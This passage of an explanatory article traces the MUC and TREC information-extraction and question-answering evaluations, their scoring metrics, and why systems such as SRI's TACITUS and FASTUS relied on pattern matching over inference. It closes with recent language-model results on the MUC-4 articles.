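# The MUC and TREC question-answering systems: what they extracted from text and why they inferred so little

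## What were the MUC and TREC evaluations, and what counts as inference?

The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) and the question-answering track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) were US government evaluations of computer programs that find facts in written text. MUC took place seven times between 1987 and 1998, and the TREC track ran every year from 1999 to 2007. Research groups from universities and companies built programs for a task the organizers set, ran them on material they had not seen, and received scores based on human judgments of the right answers. The texts were naval messages at first, then news stories, and in the last year blogs as well. Most of the facts were simple, such as who kidnapped a senator, when a factory will start production, or how many calories are in a Big Mac.

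We have records of how often the programs got such facts right. It is harder to determine whether the programs could also draw conclusions that no text stated, partly because "drawing a conclusion" can mean anything from recognizing a synonym to solving a puzzle.

### Who ran the evaluations, and why

MUC began at the Naval Ocean Systems Center (NOSC), a Navy laboratory in San Diego later renamed NRaD. According to *Design of the MUC-6 Evaluation* (Grishman and Sundheim, 1996), an account by two of the series' organizers, the laboratory wanted to measure and encourage research on the automatic analysis of military messages. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, was the main funder.

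The MUC evaluations tested a narrower task than the name "message understanding" suggests. Sundheim (1992) pointed out in *Message Understanding* that message understanding has no well-defined output of its own, whereas a translation program produces a translation that a judge can compare with others. The organizers therefore tested understanding through information extraction, which means filling a fixed record with facts of a chosen kind from a text. Xu (2024) notes in *Biography of Ralph Grishman and some early history of Information Extraction* that the term "information extraction" was not yet in use at the first MUC.

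Sundheim (1993), in *The Message Understanding Conferences*, writes that information extraction became part of Tipster, a government research program on text processing, because the technology had shown promise in the early rounds between 1987 and 1991. Tipster then adopted the MUC format for its own tests. Chinchor (1998), in *Overview of MUC-7/MET-2*, places every MUC from the third onward under Tipster. Groups with large DARPA contracts competed alongside others who, according to Sundheim, came for a well-defined task with free materials, the company of their peers and publicity. The Naval Research Laboratory, another Navy institution, organized the final round with technical help from the contractor SAIC, as Marsh (1998) records in *TIPSTER Information Extraction Evaluation*.

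The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, had used TREC since 1992 to compare programs for searching document collections. In 1999 it added a question-answering track, in which programs answer questions written in ordinary language. NIST's *Overview* of that first year describes the track as the first large-scale evaluation of question answering that was not restricted to one subject area. *Overview of the TREC 2007 Question Answering Track* (Dang, Kelly and Lin, 2007) says the purpose was to foster research on systems that "directly return answers, rather than documents containing answers".

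### The shared format

In each MUC round, groups received sample texts and instructions on what to extract, and then built or adapted a program, which took most groups about six months for MUC-5. Shortly before the conference, the organizers sent out a set of new texts. The groups ran their programs unchanged on these texts and submitted the output, and the organizers scored it against a hand-prepared answer key. Only groups that took part in the evaluation could attend the conference.

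TREC kept the unseen test and the ban on human help. In 2007 groups had two weeks to download the questions and submit their results, and their systems had to process the questions entirely automatically. After the groups submitted their results, two NIST assessors independently judged each response to a factoid question (one with a short factual answer, such as a name, date or number), and a third decided where they disagreed. Assessors could therefore accept a correct answer that nobody had thought of in advance, as long as the document the system cited supported it.

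The two series also differed in the amount of text. MUC-7 used a test set of 100 articles for most of its tasks, few enough for a program to process each one in full. The 2007 TREC collection held about 907,000 news articles, plus blog posts from some 100,000 feeds, so a system first had to find the few relevant documents.

MUC developed this format over several rounds. *Survey of the Message Understanding Conferences* (Sundheim and Chinchor, 1993) describes a first meeting at which six organizations tried their programs on two paragraphs from naval messages, after practising on ten others. There was no defined task and no scoring. Two years later there was a task, an answer key and a final test of five messages, which the organizers scored by hand. By MUC-3, fifteen groups took part and a program did much of the scoring. The sixth round, described in *Message Understanding Conference* (Grishman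 and Sundheim, 1996), had sixteen participants, and the seventh had eighteen.

| Evaluation | Year | Text source | Subject or kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUC-1 | 1987 | Naval messages | Naval sightings and engagements, no set task |
| MUC-2 | 1989 | Naval messages | Naval sightings and engagements |
| MUC-3 | 1991 | Foreign Broadcast Information Service: news and broadcasts | Terrorism in Latin America |
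| MUC-4 | 1992 | Foreign Broadcast Information Service | Terrorism in Latin America |
| MUC-5 | 1993 | News articles in English and Japanese | Joint ventures; microchip manufacture |
| MUC-6 | 1995 | *Wall Street Journal* | Changes of company executives |
| MUC-7 | 1998 | New York Times News Service | Air accidents (training); launches of vehicles (test) |
| TREC | 1999–2002 | Newswire | Mainly factoid questions |
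| TREC | 2003 | Newswire | Factoid, list and definition questions |
| TREC | 2004–2006 | Newswire | Series of questions about one person, organization or thing; also events from 2005 |
| TREC | 2007 | Newswire and blogs | Series of questions, as before |

### Retrieval, extraction and question answering

Grishman and Sundheim reproduce one of the MUC-3 texts, an April 1990 news report from Bogotá. Three heavily armed men forced a Liberal senator, Federico Estrada Vélez, out of his car at a traffic light in Medellín and into a blue Renault. Hours later, a group called "the Extraditables" telephoned the police and the media to claim responsibility.

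An information retrieval program finds the documents in a collection that bear on a request. Given the request "kidnappings in Colombia", it would return this whole report, along with others, for a person to read. A question-answering program would answer "In which city did the kidnappers seize Senator Estrada?" with "Medellín". An extraction program would produce a template, the record that a MUC system had to fill for each event, with a slot for each piece of information. The key for this report gives 3 April 1990 as the date, kidnapping as the type of incident, "three heavily armed men" as the individual perpetrators, "the Extraditables" as the organization behind them, Estrada as the victim, government official as the type of victim, and Medellín as the location. Slots that do not apply to a kidnapping stay empty.

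A template is in effect a fixed set of questions that the program tries to answer from every text: what kind of incident it was, when and where it happened, who did it, and to whom. A MUC group knew these questions from the start and could spend months collecting the ways journalists write about bombs and hostages. Its program could also ignore most of the text. Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues (1997), in *FASTUS*, a description of a MUC system from the research institute SRI International, guess that only about a tenth of the text in the MUC-4 terrorist reports was relevant to the task.

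TREC groups had no such list. The 2007 questions covered 70 topics, including the fashion house Chanel, Lyme disease, kumquats, Barack Obama and the Mars rovers. A group could prepare for the kinds of answer that questions tend to need, such as persons and dates, but hardly for the subjects. However, each TREC question contained words that a program could look for in the documents. A MUC system had only a general description of an event and had to detect when a text contained one.

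Programs could already answer questions in English in the early 1970s. The LUNAR system answered geologists' questions about the chemistry of the Apollo moon rocks, such as "What is the average concentration of aluminum in high alkali rocks?" The McGovern Foundation's *April 4, 1973* takes this example from a 1973 magazine article. LUNAR could calculate an average that nobody had written down, but it worked from a database in which people had already sorted the facts into fields. MUC and TREC systems had to start from prose.

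### Recall, precision and the F-score

MUC-2 established the two main measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of the possible answers that a system found, and precision is the share of the answers it gave that were right. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate them with a system that faces 100 possible answers, gives 80 and gets 60 right, so its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. A system can usually raise one measure by accepting a lower score on the other. If it answers only when it is nearly certain, precision tends to rise and recall tends to fall.

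To rank systems by a single number, the organizers of MUC-4 borrowed the F-score from the information-retrieval researcher C. J. van Rijsbergen. With precision *P* and recall *R*, the formula is

$$F = \frac{(\beta^2 + 1)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where β is the weight. At β = 1 the two measures count equally and F is their harmonic mean. For the system in the example it comes to 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, about 67%. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of two numbers, so lopsided systems do badly. Chinchor and Sundheim (1993), in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, compare a system with 50% recall and 50% precision to one with 20% recall and 80% precision. The ordinary average is the same for both, but the first has an F-score of 50% and the second only 32%. The organizers hoped this would push developers to improve both measures together.

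A weight (β) above 1 favours recall. Chinchor and Sundheim define β as the importance of recall relative to precision, so β = 2 treats recall as twice as important. The FASTUS paper gives the right formula but wrongly says that a higher β favours precision. In the example, where precision is 75% and recall is 60%, the F-score is 67% at β = 1. It falls towards recall, to 62.5%, at β = 2 and rises towards precision, to about 71%, at β = 0.5. TREC later used a weight of 3 for its most open-ended questions, so those scores favour recall.

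Recall and precision don't distinguish between putting the wrong name in a slot that has a right answer and filling a slot that should have stayed empty. Suppose the 20 wrong answers in the example were all of the first kind. Then the system filled 20 slots wrongly and missed 20 others, which makes 40 errors in 100 slots. If all 20 were of the second kind, it missed 40 right answers and added 20 spurious ones, which makes 60 errors in 120 slots. Recall and precision are the same in both cases, but the error rate is 40% in the first and 50% in the second. MUC-5 made this error rate its official measure and kept recall, precision and F as unofficial ones for comparison with earlier years.

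A slot that both the system and the answer key left blank did not count toward any of these measures. Chinchor and Sundheim explain that a system could leave a slot blank either because it had determined that nothing belonged there or because it lacked the knowledge to fill it. Credit for blanks would also have inflated the scores of immature systems, many of which left almost every slot empty.

The scores also do not reflect how a system arrived at an answer. A correct slot earned the same credit whether the program inferred its contents or matched a phrase that usually signals a kidnapping.

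### Four steps from matching to inference

Inference here means reaching a conclusion that is not stated in any single passage (a short stretch of a document), either from the text alone or with background knowledge. Programs can fall short of a human reader in different ways, so it helps to separate four steps. The examples are about an invented shipyard.

1. Matching different wording. The question is "Who founded the Norvik shipyard?", and a newspaper has the sentence "Marta Lind set up the Norvik shipyard in 1921." The program only has to know that "set up" can mean "founded".

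2. Combining sentences of one document. An obituary reads: "Marta Lind set up the Norvik shipyard in 1921. She died in Bergen." To answer "Where did the founder of the Norvik shipyard die?", the program must recognize that "she" and "Marta Lind" are the same person, a relation that linguists call coreference, and then join the two facts.

3. Combining documents. The question is "How many ships did the Norvik yard launch in 1930?" One newspaper reports the launch of the *Corvina* in March and another that of the *Petrel* in October. The answer, two, is in neither. The program also needs some assurance that it has found all the reports and that they do not describe the same ship.

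4. Chaining answers or adding background knowledge. The question is "What was the home country of the founder of the yard that built the *Corvina*?" The program has to find the yard first, then the yard's founder, then her home town, which an article gives as Turku. If no article adds that Turku is in Finland, the program must bring that fact with it.

Every step except the first is inference by this definition. The kidnapping in Medellín already requires the second step. The report mentions the armed men in its first paragraph and the Extraditables only in the next, so a system must link the two paragraphs to the same crime to fill both perpetrator slots.

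The steps describe what a program has to put together, which is a poor guide to how hard a person would find it. Sundheim and Chinchor mention, among other failures, that MUC systems did not recognize that vehicles whose roofs had collapsed in a bomb explosion were damaged. Any reader would see this immediately. It doesn't require a second sentence or document, but it does require knowing that a collapsed roof is damage, so it belongs on the fourth step. However, a programmer could add "roof collapsed" to a list of phrases that signal damage, and the program would then get the case right by matching words. The same correct answer can therefore be inference in one system and a lookup in another, and to tell which it was, we have to look at how the program worked as well as at its score.

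## What did MUC systems have to extract, and how accurate were they?

### One bombing, slot by slot

A MUC-4 report datelined San Salvador, 19 April 1989, concerns the killing of Roberto Garcia Alvarado, the attorney general of El Salvador. Hobbs and colleagues reprint a few of its sentences and part of the answer key. First, President-elect Alfredo Cristiani condemns the killing and accuses the FMLN, a guerrilla front, of the crime. In the next sentence, a bomb that "urban guerrillas" had placed on Garcia Alvarado's vehicle explodes as it stops at an intersection in downtown San Salvador. The vice president-elect then gives a second account, in which "an individual" puts a bomb on the roof while the car waits at a light. According to the last sentences, Garcia Alvarado's driver "escaped unscathed" and one of his two bodyguards was injured.

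The table places each slot on the scale from matching words to using background knowledge.

| Slot | Answer in the key | What a system had to work out | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 19 April 1989 | The attack took place on the date of the report; no reprinted sentence dates it | Background knowledge |
| Location | El Salvador: San Salvador | The city is in the text; the country follows from the city | Matching for the city, background knowledge for the country |
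| Type of incident | Bombing | A bomb exploded | Matching |
| Individual perpetrators | "urban guerrillas" | They placed the bomb | Matching |
| Organization responsible | "FMLN" | The "crime" in Cristiani's accusation is the bombing in the next sentence | Joining sentences |
| Confidence | Suspected or accused by authorities | A president-elect counts as an authority | Background knowledge |
| Physical target | "vehicle" | The bomb was on it | Matching |
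| Effect on the vehicle | Some damage | A bomb that explodes on a car damages it | Background knowledge |
| Name and description of the main victim | Roberto Garcia Alvarado, attorney general | The "Garcia Alvarado" of the bombing is the man with the full name and title in the first sentence | Joining sentences |
| Other human targets | "driver", "bodyguards" | They were in the car when the bomb exploded | Joining sentences, background knowledge |
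| Effect on the people | Death, no injury, injury | "One of them" is a bodyguard, and the bomb caused the injury | Joining sentences |

Only the type of incident, the guerrillas, the vehicle and the name of the city come straight from the wording of one sentence, so completing the template for this bombing requires inference in the sense used here. MUC systems did not have to combine documents, because a template described an event as one article reported it.

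As with the collapsed roofs, a programmer could supply much of the background knowledge in advance, such as a list of cities and their countries. Links between sentences are harder to prepare for because they differ from article to article. Sundheim (1992) reports in *Overview of the Fourth Message Understanding Evaluation and Conference* that almost every group had trouble deciding when and how to combine information from several sentences. Systems generally merged or split templates according to whether their contents were compatible, without tracking what the text was about from one sentence to the next. Such a system could easily take the two accounts of the bomb in San Salvador for two separate attacks. It would then produce an extra template and could lose points for every slot it had filled in that template.

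The organizers tried to measure this ability separately at MUC-4, using small samples of text that they expected to be easy or hard. The texts they expected to be easy turned out not to be, and Sundheim concluded that something else about the samples had confounded the results. So the main evidence we have is the overall scores, which combine slots of every kind.

### From 10 slots to 47, and back to a simpler template

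The MUC-2 template for naval messages had 10 slots. Grishman and Sundheim count 18 slots at MUC-3, 24 at MUC-4 and 47 at MUC-5. The MUC-5 joint-venture task spread its 47 slots over 11 types of linked template and had more than 40 pages of instructions.

A longer template did not always require more inference. Some of the new MUC-4 slots came from splitting old ones. For instance, "attempted bombing" was a single answer in 1991, but MUC-4 put "bombing" in one slot and "attempted" in another. The organizers also added slots for the weapon and for the number of targets of each kind. They removed one inference by requiring the total number of targets only where the article stated it, so systems never had to calculate it.

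MUC-5 again required systems to do arithmetic. In the sample article, the Japanese company Bridgestone Sports forms a joint venture to make golf clubs in Taiwan. The article first describes its two partners only as "a local concern" and "a Japanese trading house". Two paragraphs later, it says the new company is owned 75% by Bridgestone Sports, 15% by Union Precision Casting of Taiwan, and the remainder by Taga Co. The answer key lists Taga's share as 10%, which a system had to calculate. It also lists Taga as Japanese. The sentence that names Taga mentions only that it trades with Taiwan, so a system had to work out that Taga was the trading house mentioned in the opening sentence. Other slots, including one for a two-digit industry code, required reference lists.

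With the linked templates, a system could record that a perpetrator belonged to a unit within a larger organization, or attach separate facts to each of several victims. The flat MUC-4 template had no good way to do either. But most groups spent six months on MUC-5, and much of that work was useful only for joint ventures or microchips. For MUC-6, the organizers wanted a template that a group could prepare for in a few weeks. They chose changes of company executives as the subject, with only five slots specific to it (not counting links between records), and gave the groups one month.

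The organizers also separated out the records for organizations and people, so that a group could write the code for these once and reuse it for any subject. An organization's record had six slots: name, shorter names, type, description, location and country. Systems were supposed to fill a slot only with information that the text gave explicitly, except that they could infer the country from an explicit location. In the organizers' example, an article mentions "Coke headquarters in Atlanta", and the answer key has Coca-Cola as the name, Coke as a shorter name, Atlanta as the location and the United States as the country. The description stays empty because the passage contains none. If a system had used outside information to add that Coca-Cola makes soft drinks, the scorers would have counted the addition as spurious.

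Because of the rule, knowledge about the world, apart from geography, had little value in this part of the test. Organization records still required some inference, such as recognizing that Coke and Coca-Cola were the same company.

### Peter Kim's new job

The succession template was less strict. One test article, about the advertising agency McCann-Erickson, contains the words "Peter Kim was hired from WPP Group's J. Walter Thompson last September" and, in the same sentence, gives his new post as "vice chairman, chief strategy officer, world-wide". In the answer key, Kim takes up that post at McCann and is already on the job. His previous employer is J. Walter Thompson, listed as a separate organization, and the reason for the vacancy is "other or unknown".

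The sentence about Kim does not include McCann's name, so a system had to take it from the previous sentence. A system could infer that Kim had already started from "last September", the date of the article, and an assumption about how long people take to start a job. To classify J. Walter Thompson as an outside organization, a system had to know or assume that the firm did not belong to the same company as McCann.

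The two annotators who prepared the key had no substantive disagreement about the article, but the systems did badly on it. According to Sundheim, in *Overview of Results of the MUC-6 Evaluation*, only two of the eleven systems produced anything recognizable as the Kim event. The better of the two listed him as vice chairman of the WPP Group, cut off half his title, left open whether he had started, and gave no previous employer. A common cause was that many systems did not treat "hire" as a sign that someone was taking a post. This is a failure to match wording, the most basic step on the scale, rather than a failure of inference.

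Another error on the same article occurred when New York University's system did try to connect facts. The article reports that John Dooner, McCann's incoming chairman, had talked to the head of another agency, Ammirati & Puris, about buying it. The system recorded Ammirati & Puris as Dooner's previous employer.

Across all the test articles, the error rate rose with the difficulty of the slot. Lower figures are better.

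| Slot in the MUC-6 succession task | Lowest error rate | Median error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person is entering or leaving the post | 47% | 55% |
| Title of the post | 52% | 65% |
| Reason for the vacancy | 56% | 70% |
| Whether the person is on the job now | 62% | 71% |
| The person's other organization | 70% | 79% |
| Relation between the two organizations | 72% | 86% |

Sundheim says that three of these slots depend on inference. Systems often had to infer the reason for the vacancy and whether the person was on the job from subtle cues in the wording, and the relation between the organizations also required knowledge of the world. These three slots have higher error rates than the two simplest ones, as expected if inference was the obstacle.

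The pattern also has other causes. The name of the other organization is often in the text, as it is for Kim, yet systems did almost as badly on it as on the relation between the organizations. Two systems never filled either slot, although more than half of the relevant records in the key had data for both. With one month to prepare, groups had good reason to leave out slots that applied only some of the time. Even on the easiest slot, the best system had an error rate of 47%, partly because a system that overlooked an event also missed every slot that went with it.

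People also found these slots hard. The organizers wrote an appendix of rules of thumb for deciding whether someone was on the job, but the annotators had trouble applying them. Sundheim later suggested dropping the three inferential slots to concentrate on the core facts of each event.

### The best scores

The best results for complete event templates look much the same from year to year.

| Evaluation | Task | Recall | Precision | F-score | Preparation |
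|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUC-4 (1992) | Terrorism | 62% | 53% | 57% | Same subject as the year before |
| MUC-5 (1993) | Joint ventures | 57% | 64% | 60% | About six months, longer for some |
| MUC-6 (1995) | Executive succession | 47% | 70% | 56% | One month |

The F-scores here give recall and precision equal weight.

We cannot tell from these three numbers whether the technology improved, because the subjects, templates and preparation times all differed. The MUC-5 result is also not for English. Its F-score matches the top score that Sundheim lists for joint ventures in Japanese, 60.07. The best system on the English version reached 52.75, and the best on English articles about microchips reached 49.18. Grishman and Sundheim (1996) warn in *Message Understanding Conference-6* that results on different subjects are hard to compare, but they still count it as a success that groups could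 match earlier scores after a few weeks of work.

MUC-3 and MUC-4 allow the fairest comparison between years because they shared a subject. The organizers converted the 1991 output to the 1992 format and scored both years on the slots they had in common. A typical system that took part in both gained around 10 points on the F-score in its second year on the task, even though the 1992 articles were slightly harder.

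The best systems were also far ahead of the average one in 1992. The top score in the table comes from a test set of articles published in late 1988, before the period of the training articles, and the average F-score on that set was only 32%. On the other set, from the same period as the training articles, the best system had 58% recall and 55% precision, and the average F-score was 31%. The best and average scores were both slightly higher on the late-1988 set, although Sundheim had expected systems to do worse on the unfamiliar period. The late-1988 set had fewer relevant articles and fewer articles with several incidents, which may have made up for the change of period.

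At MUC-6 the systems' scores were closer together. Most had recall between 40% and 50% and precision between 60% and 70%, and differences of up to 15 points were not always statistically significant. Grishman and Sundheim suspected that many groups had solved the same easy problems and failed on the same hard ones, but they had not yet done the analysis to confirm it. It was much easier to decide whether an article was about executive succession than to fill in the template. One system found 98% of the relevant articles with a precision above 80%.

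### How well people did

People could not get a perfect score either. Sundheim estimated in 1992 that trained annotators would reach about 75% recall and 85% precision on the MUC-4 task, which gives an F-score of about 80%. The estimate was based on experience, as nobody had measured human performance properly. At MUC-6 two annotators filled in succession templates for the same 30 articles, and their agreement was about 83% when measured with the scoring program. Hobbs and colleagues cite studies in which agreement ranged from 65% to 80% for extraction tasks in general. The best systems at MUC-4 and MUC-6 therefore scored roughly 70% as high as a person would have.

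Sundheim blamed the low human scores mainly on gaps in the rules and vagueness in the articles. For example, an attack whose only target was a "naval attache" was relevant if the annotator classed him as a diplomat, but not if the annotator classed him as active military. Annotators also had to distinguish terrorism from guerrilla warfare and from the shooting of drug traffickers. They had to leave out incidents more than two months old unless the article contained new information, which was hard to judge without knowing what earlier articles had reported. Systems could therefore lose points on such articles without misreading them.

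### Names, descriptions and events

Systems came closest to human performance at finding named entities, which are the names of people, organizations and places, along with dates and amounts. The best MUC-6 system, from the company SRA, had 96% recall and 97% precision. Its F-score was 96.42, while two human annotators compared with each other scored 96.68. Half of the 20 systems scored above 90.

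The test was fairly narrow. It used 30 *Wall Street Journal* articles, in which capital letters indicate most names. When SRA ran its system on an all-capitals version, recall fell to 85% and precision to 89%. Removing the lists of known names lowered recall by only three points and precision by one. Some of the remaining mistakes came from a lack of common sense. In the McCann article, Dooner had lost 60 pounds over three and a half months, and systems commonly marked the 60 pounds as money. Six of the eleven systems that built records for people and organizations mistook McCann-Erickson for a person.

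Descriptions were much harder to extract than names. For phrases such as "the big Hollywood talent agency", the best MUC-6 system had 38% recall and 51% precision, an F-score of 44%. These scores cover only organizations, because the record for a person had no slot for a description. A description is often next to the name, but it can be several paragraphs away, and then a system has to recognize that both refer to the same organization. The scoring also lowered the results, because an answer got no credit unless it matched the key exactly, and agreement between annotators was relatively low on this slot. We can't say how much of the gap between 96% and 38% is due to inference and how much to strict marking.

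MUC-7 divided extraction into five tasks. *Information Extraction, Automatic* (Cunningham, 2004) illustrates them with a story about a shiny red rocket fired on Tuesday, the brainchild of Dr. Big Head, a staff scientist at We Build Rockets Inc. The table combines Cunningham's rounded figures for good systems of the period with Sundheim's MUC-6 figures for agreement between annotators.

| MUC-7 task | In the rocket story | Good systems | Agreement between annotators at MUC-6 |
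|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | "Tuesday" and "We Build Rockets Inc." are names to mark | About 95% | 97% |
| Coreference | "It" is the rocket | 50–60% | 80% recall, 82% precision |
| Template elements | The rocket is shiny and red | About 80% | 93% |
| Template relations | Dr. Head works for We Build Rockets | About 75% | New at MUC-7 |
| Scenario template | A rocket launch took place on Tuesday | About 60% | About 83% |

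Marsh (1998) describes the official MUC-7 results in similar terms: performance stayed relatively high on named entities and template elements, and the other tasks needed more research. The scores broadly fall as a task requires a system to connect more pieces of text. Coreference is the exception, because it is only one ingredient of an event template and still has the lowest scores. In a finished template, a system needs only some of the links between expressions, whereas the coreference task counted all of them. (Coreference was also the only one of three planned MUC-6 tests of deeper understanding that the organizers kept.)

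Sundheim made a similar distinction within the named-entity task. Systems were extremely accurate when they could identify a name from its form or the words next to it, but much less accurate when they needed knowledge of the world or inferences from the structure of the text. The scores for names were so high because the great majority of names are of the first, easier kind.

### The same articles in 2026

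Researchers still use the MUC-4 articles as a test. Zubillaga, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Do not be greedy, THINK TWICE*, gave language models written guidelines and one article at a time, and had them fill in templates. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 29.5 without any training examples. Qwen3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 42.5 after training on MUC-4 articles. For that score, it wrote 64 candidate templates for each article, and a second trained model selected one. The best earlier system, from 2023, had scored 35.2.

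These figures are lower than the 57 of 1992, but the two tests were scored differently. Zubillaga and colleagues score the type of incident and five lists: individual perpetrators, organizations behind them, physical targets, victims and weapons. They do not score dates, places or effects on the targets. Many of the 24 slots of 1992 required only a choice from a fixed list, and Sundheim found that systems did better on those than on slots that required words from the article. Five of the six fields in the new test require words from the article. The new test's scoring formula, CEAF-RME, dates from 2023. In 1992 a person could also review doubtful answers and accept, say, "urban guerrillas" where the key had "urban terrorists". To find out whether GPT-5.5 beats the best system of 1992, someone would have to score both systems' output the same way.

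A score of only 29.5 is still surprising for a model as capable as GPT-5.5, which is unlikely to have much trouble understanding a two-page news report about a kidnapping. A more plausible explanation is that the answer key depends on many small decisions by the annotators, about which incidents count and which words to copy into a slot, that a model cannot fully recover from written guidelines. The problems with the naval attaché and the two-month limit are examples.

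The results for Qwen3 fit this explanation. Without training on MUC-4, it scored 23.0 when it gave a single answer. When the trained selector chose among 64 answers from the same untrained model, the score rose to 33.5, above GPT-5.5's. So the untrained model had often written a template closer to the key, but it lacked a way to identify which one the annotators would have preferred. Training the model itself on MUC-4 articles raised its single-answer score to 36.0.

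This is only indirect evidence, because a trained selector may also reject templates with plain reading errors. Reasoning also matters somewhat. The untrained Qwen3 scored 23.0 when it reasoned before answering and 17.7 when it did not. Li, Han and colleagues (2025) write in *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* that language models often lose track of who played which role when the evidence is spread over a long text or several documents. This is probably a smaller problem with MUC-4 articles, which are at most two pages long. Separating these causes would require checking whether a careful reader would call each error a mistake.

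The newest model with a published MUC-4 score appears to be GPT-5.5 (23 April 2026 version), which scored 29.5. Zubillaga and colleagues tested it only without training. They also could not use their selection method on it, because they could not control how it sampled its answers, which hardly varied. The score is therefore a poor guide to how well the best current models could do this task, especially if given examples of how the annotators worked.

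## Why did pattern matching replace inference at MUC?

SRI International entered MUC-3 in 1991 with a program called TACITUS, which reasoned about what each sentence must mean. In 1992 SRI entered FASTUS, which mostly matched patterns of words, and got much better results. Largely the same researchers built both programs for nearly the same task, so their papers are the best evidence we have on why pattern matching replaced inference at MUC. However, the papers are only one group's account of why it changed its approach.

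### How TACITUS interpreted a sentence

TACITUS stands for The Abductive Commonsense Inference Text Understanding System. Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues, in *The TACITUS System*, write that SRI had been developing it since 1985, originally to study inference in language. At MUC-3 it processed a sentence in three main steps:

1. It parsed the sentence, which means working out its full grammatical structure, with a grammar of about 160 rules and a dictionary of about 12,000 entries.
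2. It translated the parse into a logical form, a list of everything that has to be true for the sentence to be true.
3. It tried to prove each item on the list from what it had already read and from axioms, which are general rules such as "an explosion causes damage". It could also assume an item without proof, at a cost. The set of assumptions with the lowest total cost became its interpretation.

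The search for the lowest-cost assumptions is abductive inference, which reasons from an effect to a possible cause: there was damage, so perhaps there was an explosion. Deduction would reason from the explosion to the damage. An abductive conclusion can be wrong, because other things cause damage too, and the costs are a way to choose between competing explanations.

*Translation by Abduction* (Hobbs and Kameyama, 1990) uses the sentence "The Tokyo office called." An office cannot make a telephone call, so a reader understands that someone who works there did. In the example, the program's knowledge base already includes a man named John who works for an office in Tokyo. The paper gives no costs, but *Interpretation as Abduction* (Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues, 1988) sets an illustrative cost in dollars for each kind of phrase. The table applies those costs to the sentence.

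| What has to be true | Cost of assuming it | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Someone made a call | $3 | Assumes it |
| The caller is a person | $10 | Proves it: John is a person |
| The caller has some connection with the office | $20 | Proves it: John works there |
| There is such an office | $10 | Proves it: the office is already known |
| The office has some connection with Tokyo | $20 | Proves it: the office is in Tokyo |

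The total cost is $3. If the program knew the office but not John, it would also have to assume a person and an unspecified connection, and the cost would be $33.

The penalty for each assumption reflects how people normally write. A verb usually gives the reader new information, so assuming that the call took place carries a low penalty. A phrase with "the" usually refers to something the reader can identify, so assuming that the thing exists without identifying it carries a high one. Assuming an unspecified connection carries the highest penalty, because a program that merely assumes the connection has failed to interpret the sentence. The researchers expected to find the right penalties by experiment.

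The program counted the cost of an assumption only once, even if the assumption helped to explain two facts. Suppose two facts cost $10 each to assume, and each follows from a pair of causes that cost $6 apiece. Explaining one fact costs $12, so it is cheaper to assume it. But if the two pairs have a cause in common, three causes explain both facts for $18, which is less than the $20 for assuming them separately. The program therefore favoured interpretations in which the same assumption explained several parts of a text.

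### The cargo train from Lima

One of the MUC-3 practice articles reports that a cargo train from Lima derailed before dawn after hitting a dynamite charge. An inspector, Eulogio Flores, died in "the explosion". Police said "the incident" happened past midnight in the Carahuaichi-Jaurin area.

The article never says that the charge exploded or that anyone planted a bomb. In *Robust Processing of Real-World Natural-Language Texts*, Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues list what TACITUS had to know to recognize a terrorist bombing. A "dynamite charge" is a charge made of dynamite, and things made of dynamite are bombs. Hitting a bomb makes it explode, explosions cause damage, derailing is a kind of damage, and planting a bomb is a terrorist act.

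With these rules, TACITUS could conclude that hitting the charge caused an explosion and that the explosion derailed the train. It could then conclude that the same explosion killed Flores, since this required assuming only one explosion instead of two. When police referred to "the incident", they could have meant the explosion, the death or the derailment, but all three happened together, so the time and place belonged in the same template whichever they meant. This is inference with background knowledge, the last of the four steps from matching to inference.

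The program had about 550 axioms for the terrorism task, some 430 of which connected particular words to the kinds of incident MUC asked about. A separate classification of people and objects ruled out contradictory interpretations. For example, the victims of a terrorist act had to be what the developers called "good guys", such as civilians and judges. Soldiers never counted as good guys, because the MUC rules excluded guerrilla attacks on the armed forces.

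### Thirty-six hours for 100 articles

On the 100 test articles of MUC-3, TACITUS had 25% recall and 48% precision. Its precision was 65% when templates for events not in the answer key were left out. By SRI's account, this was the highest precision of any site, while its recall was in the middle. The run took 36 hours, or more than 20 minutes per article. The group later called this "simply too embarrassing" to have to report.

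Hobbs and colleagues blamed TACITUS's slowness on the time it spent trying to interpret text irrelevant to the task. A filter used word statistics and keywords to choose which sentences to interpret. In the first 20 test articles, it passed 137 of 370 sentences, but only 47 of those were relevant, so about two thirds of the sentences TACITUS interpreted could not have contributed to a template. A stricter filter would have excluded more of the relevant sentences too.

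The parser was also slow. TACITUS took 77 seconds to parse one 27-word sentence, which was about the average length. Hobbs and colleagues note that sentences of 60 to 100 words were not rare in the articles, and that full parsing of such sentences is slow and error-prone.

The group traced 269 mistakes in those 20 articles to their causes. The most common cause, with 49 mistakes, was missing simple axioms, such as the fact that "bishop" is a profession. Another 14 came from missing more complex knowledge. For instance, when a terrorist organization's flag was left at the site of a bombing, TACITUS could not infer who had carried out the attack. In 25 cases it wrongly treated two things as one. It ran out of time for a proof in only 28 cases, which the developers called a pleasant surprise.

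These counts are a rough guide, because one small failure could cause errors in many slots. Two wrong dictionary entries and three unknown words caused 23% of the mistakes, and one mishandled semicolon could lower recall by four points.

### FASTUS and the Bridgestone article

In December 1991, SRI originally planned FASTUS as a preprocessor for TACITUS. FASTUS consists of finite-state machines, which read text from left to right and keep track only of which of a fixed number of states they are in. After "bomb was placed by", for example, a machine might be in a state where it records the next noun phrase as the perpetrator. Finite-state machines are very fast, but they cannot describe the whole of English grammar because they cannot handle clauses nested to arbitrary depth.

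The version SRI used at MUC-4 had four steps. It searched each sentence for trigger words such as "hostage", grouped the words into phrases, matched the phrases to 95 patterns, and merged the results. SRI later dropped the triggers, recognized names and fixed expressions in a separate stage, and grouped words into phrases in two stages instead of one. The table shows the five resulting stages on the first two sentences of the article about Bridgestone's joint venture in Taiwan. The second sentence names the new company and gives its capital, the start of production in January 1990 and a monthly output of 20,000 clubs.

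| Stage | What the program does | Example from the article |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Names and fixed expressions | Recognizes groups of words that act as one unit | "Bridgestone Sports Co."; "set up"; "joint venture" |
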